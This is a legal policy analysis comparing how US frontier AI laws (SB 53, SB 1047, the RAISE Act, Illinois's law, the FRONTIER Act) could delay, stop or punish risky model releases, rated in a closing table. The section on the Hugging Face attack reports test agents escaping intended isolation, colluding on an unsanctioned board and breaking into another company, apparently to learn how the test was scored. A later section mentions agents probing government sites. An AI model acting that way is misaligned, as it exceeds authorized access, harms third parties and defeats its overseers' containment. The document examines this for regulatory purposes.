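An official with the power to suspend a product can use it to punish the product's maker. Early in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, said this violated the company's rights to free speech and due process. He had signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, so he was not neutral. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause would not have prevented the designation, which had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

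The bill makes an abusive suspension harder to hide, because the Secretary must explain each order to Congress and to the company, and a final order must withstand a judge's review. But these checks work slowly. A Secretary who wanted to help a favoured company could disrupt a rival's launch with a provisional order and let it lapse on day 45. Anthropic's requirement of a judge's approval protects better against that kind of abuse, though it is somewhat slower.

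The opposite failure, in which the Secretary doesn't act, seems just as likely under an administration that dislikes AI regulation. Section 8 gives no one a way to force the Secretary to act, even after an independent verification organization has reported an imminent catastrophic risk. The exclusivity clause would also stop other federal officials from acting on that ground. Requiring the Secretary to issue a written decision on each referral within a few days would at least make inaction visible.

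### Due process before and after an order

The Supreme Court has often let the government act first and hold the hearing afterward when public safety is at stake. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately close mines that posed an imminent danger. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it allowed regulators to suspend an indicted bank officer under a law that could keep him waiting 90 days for a decision, three times as long as a 30-day wait after a provisional order.

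But the mine owners could ask a court for relief soon after a closure, and a grand jury had already found grounds to charge the banker. A developer under a provisional order would have had neither protection, and its executives could have faced prison for disobeying an order that no court had been able to review. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government convict a meat seller who could not challenge wartime price limits at his trial, but only because he could have challenged them earlier in a special court. Congress could answer most of this objection by letting a judge hear an urgent challenge to a provisional order while it stays in force.

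### Who would recognise the danger

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that emergency proposals in California and Congress assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe. The department would need staff who could test a new model within days, understand why its safeguards failed, and estimate what an attacker could do with it. In November, Gottheimer said that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, which is his argument for using the NSA. Commerce has its own AI safety researchers, but section 8 would have them advise on decisions worth billions of dollars, possibly over a weekend.

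The bill also gives the department an incentive not to publish its methods. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published relevant methods, so by publishing none, the department can suspend a model without an assessment. A court would still expect a reasoned explanation for a final order, but a provisional order could be issued with very little support. Requiring Commerce to publish its methods by a fixed date would remove this incentive and help developers see which test results were likely to lead to an order.

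### A bill drafted by a company it would regulate

Anthropic has a clear interest in a high threshold and a judge's approval, especially after the June halt, when it lost access to its own models for 19 days. A spokesperson defended the draft's policies as "sensible". The halt is also a fair reason to want those protections, which would benefit other developers equally. The draft's origin is a better reason to read it closely than to reject it. The passages to check are those where caution about government power also saves the company money, such as the short list of dangers and the evaluators whom developers would pay.

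On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that includes independent safety testing and government authority to block models judged unsafe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that it also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successors. Anthropic's draft from weeks earlier had required the government to prove that a catastrophe was imminent before it could act. The government would not need that proof if failing a safety test were enough to block a model.

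## Four cases tested against each remedy

Whether a government can hold a model back depends on what the developer has done and when officials find out. The first three cases are hypothetical: a large developer launches a model without its required report, launches one that exceeds the company's own risk limit, or publishes the weights of such a model overnight. Officials would have a different chance of stopping each. In the fourth case, which is real, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI had released the model involved.

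The table below rates six texts, assuming that all six are in force and that the developer is large enough to owe every duty. "Can stop" means that a judge or official could hold the model back for as long as it is dangerous. "Can delay" means that they could hold it back only until the developer performs or lawfully changes a duty. "Punishes only" means that the developer could at most be fined afterward. A general law, such as California's Unfair Competition Law, counts only if a judge would probably use it to enforce the statute's own duties.

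### A launch without the required report

On Monday morning, an employee tells the attorney general that the company will launch a model on Tuesday and that nobody has written the report.

The answer is clearest under the FRONTIER Act. The bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website requires the developer to publish its report before or at deployment, and lets the US attorney general seek an injunction to enforce that duty. A state attorney general who has opted in to receive the federal reports can also seek one. The state must normally send the federal government its complaint before filing, but it can do both at once if there is no time, so this rule should not delay the suit. A judge persuaded that the missing report would cause irreparable harm could delay the launch until the report was published.

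The RAISE Act as passed did not require a separate report on each model. Its nearest equivalent was the safety protocol, which a developer had to publish "before deploying" a model. The version published by the New York State Senate lists injunctions among the remedies for breaking that rule, so a judge could have delayed the launch in the same way.

Under the enrolled SB 1047, the protocol was due before training began. A developer that still had none on launch day would have been in breach for months. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, but a judge would have had to decide whether missing a pre-training deadline justified blocking the release of a finished model. If the order came too late, the company would probably have owed no penalty, because a missing document rarely causes harm or an imminent threat by itself.

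SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), sets the same deadline for the report as the FRONTIER Act but provides only a fine for missing it. California's attorney general could probably still get a short delay through the Unfair Competition Law. New York's Executive Law 63(12) is less useful here because it requires repeated or persistent illegality, and this company has published every earlier report. Illinois's attorney general would probably also be limited to a fine, since Latham & Watkins (2026) say that only the attorney general can enforce the law there, through civil penalties, and mention no injunction.

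SB 53 may not protect the employee in this case. Its whistleblower section covers people responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude whoever was supposed to write the report. It also protects a disclosure that the developer "has violated" the law, and on Monday the developer has not yet violated it. The employee might have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in place.

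### A launch above the company's own risk limit

Suppose a company promises in its safety framework not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are ready. Its tests show that a new model gives this help. The safeguards are not ready, but the chief executive decides to launch on Friday.

Both of the lost bans would have suited this case. An attorney general could have asked a judge to forbid the release as an unreasonable risk, with the company's own test results as the best evidence. The company would have replied that it had set its limit cautiously, well below the point of unreasonable risk. That could be true, and a judge who believed it might refuse the order. But the state would at least have started with a measurement and a limit that both came from the company.

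SB 1047 also required a developer to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", and the protocol had to describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. This provided a second argument. The company could have avoided it by rewriting the protocol on Thursday, but the ban applied regardless of the protocol's contents.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could order the company to follow its framework, but the company could respond by either installing the safeguards or weakening the promise. The Secretary of Commerce could go further and serve a provisional suspension order before Friday, without a judge. The bill requires a framework to set thresholds for abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", so a model exceeding one is good evidence of danger. It is weaker evidence that the danger is imminent, unless the courts accept the broad reading under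 which any present risk counts as imminent. The suspension power would be the only tool during the first year after enactment, because the duty to have a framework begins after that.

In California, a judge could probably use the Unfair Competition Law to hold the company to its promise until the company changed it. In New York, the company would probably face a fine of up to $1 million, unless it plans to advertise the model as safe and a judge applies the state's law against deceptive practices. In Illinois, the company could not break this duty before 2028, because the published text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires no framework until then.

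The duty to publish adds some pressure that the fines lack. Under all three state laws, a large developer's report must summarise the results of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework. A company that launched above its own limit would therefore have to publish evidence against itself on launch day or commit a second violation by hiding it. It could redact details to protect public safety, most obviously a result about biological weapons. But it would have to describe the redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allowed, and keep the original for five years, so an attorney general who saw the redaction would know what to subpoena.

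SB 53 gives its strongest protection to the people who ran the tests. Because their job is to assess risk, they may tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the company has not yet broken the law.

### Weights published overnight

Suppose instead that the company posts the model's weights at 2 a.m. without telling anyone outside the company beforehand. Strangers have copied the weights by the time the attorney general's staff arrive at work.

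Under any of the texts, punishment is the most that remains at this point, because neither a judge nor the Secretary of Commerce could recall the copies. California and New York could fine the company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, and the RAISE Act as passed would have allowed $10 million.

The FRONTIER Act's daily fine works badly here, because the company cannot end the release and would argue that it broke its framework only once. The bill does give the government one extra claim, because it lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that had been selling access to a model would need a new report before publishing the weights, if the change called for a new risk assessment. A company that skipped the report could cure the breach by publishing it later, but this would not help anyone the model had endangered.

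SB 1047 addressed copies in more detail than the later texts. Its ban covered the risk from derivatives, including copies that other people had modified with a modest amount of computing, so a developer would have had to consider what strangers might do to its weights. That would have made an unreasonable risk easier to prove, since people who hold the weights can often train away a model's safeguards. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models if the customer was using enough computing to train a covered model. That rule would not have covered someone running a downloaded copy on a few machines. The fine could have been large, but the state would have had to show harm or an imminent threat.

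These results would change if an employee called with a warning at six that evening. The Secretary could serve an order that took effect immediately, and a judge might issue a temporary order that night under SB 1047 or the RAISE Act as passed. The legal arguments would be the same as for the launch above the risk limit, with only a few hours to make them.

All of this assumes that the company broke its framework. If the framework allowed the company to publish the weights, and the company posted an accurate report when it did, it would violate none of the three state laws, however dangerous the model.

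### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. The research group METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

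No official could have prevented this attack, because even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after it ended. At most, a remedy could have halted further testing until OpenAI could contain the agents.

Rules that begin at deployment do not help with that. No transparency report was due under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because OpenAI had not released the model. The RAISE Act as passed counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, but exempted "evaluating the frontier model or other frontier models", whether or not the evaluation was safe. So the ban would not have applied, and OpenAI's main duty would have been to report the incident within 72 hours.

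SB 1047's ban exempted only "reasonable evaluation". An attorney general could have argued that the ban applied because testing hacking agents in an environment they could escape was not reasonable. Other duties in the bill applied before training started, including reasonable security against misuse of a model and reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm. A judge could have relied on these duties to suspend the tests until OpenAI improved its containment. If the break-in damaged or took property, it would also have met the bill's condition for a fine.

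The current state laws cover internal use mostly through the safety framework and the regular summaries of internal-use risk. If OpenAI's framework contained a specific promise about test environments, OpenAI could be fined for breaking it and, in California, perhaps ordered to keep it. Without such a promise, the states have little to enforce. That may be why California's attorney general relied on nuisance and unfair-competition law in his November suit.

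New York's RAISE Act also has a geographic limit. The amended text from the New York State Senate covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and the original had the same limit. A model that a company trains and tests entirely in California or Texas stays outside the Act until it reaches New York users. The limit matters little for a launch, but it could leave an internal accident outside the Act.

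New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This rule applies earlier than almost any other, but a company that has filed the statement can continue even the most dangerous test.

The state reporting deadlines apply only if the event counts as a reportable incident. If it did, OpenAI would have had until about July 23 to report it under the New York and Illinois laws, and until August 4 under SB 53, counting from the day it identified its agents. Under the Illinois law, the report would have gone straight to the attorney general as well as to the state's emergency agency. But in all three states, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the state would instead have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.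 The FRONTIER Act counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt, so OpenAI would have had to report this one within 72 hours.

After that report, the FRONTIER Act would have let the Under Secretary of Commerce order an extra outside assessment of a developer in the largest tier. The Secretary could also have suspended further internal use, which no other text lets an executive official do. The finding of catastrophic risk would have been difficult to justify. OpenAI could have cited METR's view of the agents' motive and argued that a model curious about its score is not trying to hurt anyone. The Secretary could have answered that agents willing to break into another company over a test score might do far worse for a more important goal. The Secretary's argument seems better, though a judge would want evidence that harm on the statutory scale was foreseeable.

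### Releases that companies held back themselves

In 2026, companies voluntarily stopped more work than any frontier AI statute made them stop. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). It had already paused some training for two weeks in the summer, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*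 (September 2026).

Only SB 53 could have caused these decisions directly, because none of the other five texts was in force at the time. It may have had some effect, since once a company's framework is legally binding, a lawyer can tell the chief executive that launching above its limits would be illegal, and that advice would normally stay private. But no company is publicly known to have cited SB 53, or any other frontier AI statute, as its reason.

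OpenAI's behaviour over the year also suggests that the statute was not the main cause. SB 53 was already in force in February, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex despite a plausible claim that its framework required more safeguards. By September it was shelving a model. The law had not changed, but OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and 15 state attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the attack. The company also did not tie its later pause to any filing. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Fear of lawsuits, lost customers and new legislation could explain that choice just as well as concern for safety.

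Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. A dated memo advising that a launch would breach SB 53 would show that the law mattered, especially if managers had wanted to go ahead. Records of whether companies loosened their frameworks shortly before releases would also help, since a company that regards its framework as binding has a reason to edit it first. Attorneys general could subpoena both.

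These delays are weak evidence that statutes are unnecessary. The public hears about a release that a company shelves, but may never hear about one that managers approved over a tester's objection. A company can also reverse a voluntary delay as soon as a rival launches.

### How far to trust the ratings

The main reason to distrust this table is that no court has applied any of the six texts to a developer. Only SB 53 and, for about a week, the original RAISE Act have been in force. Judges have discretion over injunctions even when a statute is clear, so "can stop" means that a judge may order a stop, not that a particular judge would. The first two cases also depend on an informant. Without one, an attorney general would probably learn of the breach after launch, when the remaining remedy might be an order to withdraw the model.

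Still, some points are clear from the wording, however a court might view the facts. SB 53 caps its own fine at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act as passed provided for an injunction as well as a ban. Nine of the 24 ratings rest on clear wording like this and are marked "wording" in the table.

The other 15 ratings are inferences. California's "can delay" ratings assume that judges would enforce SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law. If they refused, none of the three enacted state laws would be likely to delay or stop a model in any of these cases. New York's ratings assume that Executive Law 63(12) and the state's law against deceptive practices would not cover a first launch. The Illinois ratings rely on published summaries of the penalties and on the law's similarity to those of California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)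 describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the other two laws' definitions and structure, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it modelled on them in significant part. For SB 1047, the doubts concern the pre-training deadline and the meaning of "imminent" and "reasonable". The FRONTIER Act's "can stop" ratings depend on a broad reading of imminent catastrophic risk. On a narrow reading, the rating for the launch above the risk limit would change to "can delay".

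The column on published weights assumes no warning, and the column on Hugging Face concerns further testing after the attack.

| Text | Missing report | Launch above own risk limit | Weights published overnight | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Can delay (inference) | Can delay (inference) | Punishes only (wording) | Punishes only (inference) |
| RAISE Act as amended | Punishes only (inference) | Punishes only (inference) | Punishes only (wording) | Punishes only (inference) |
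| SB 315 | Punishes only (inference) | Punishes only, from 2028 (inference) | Punishes only, from 2028 (inference) | Punishes only (inference) |
| SB 1047, enrolled | Can delay (inference) | Can stop (wording) | Punishes only (inference) | Can delay (inference) |
| RAISE Act as passed | Can delay (wording) | Can stop (wording) | Punishes only (wording) | Punishes only (wording) |
| FRONTIER Act | Can delay (wording) | Can stop (inference) | Punishes only (wording) | Can stop (inference) |
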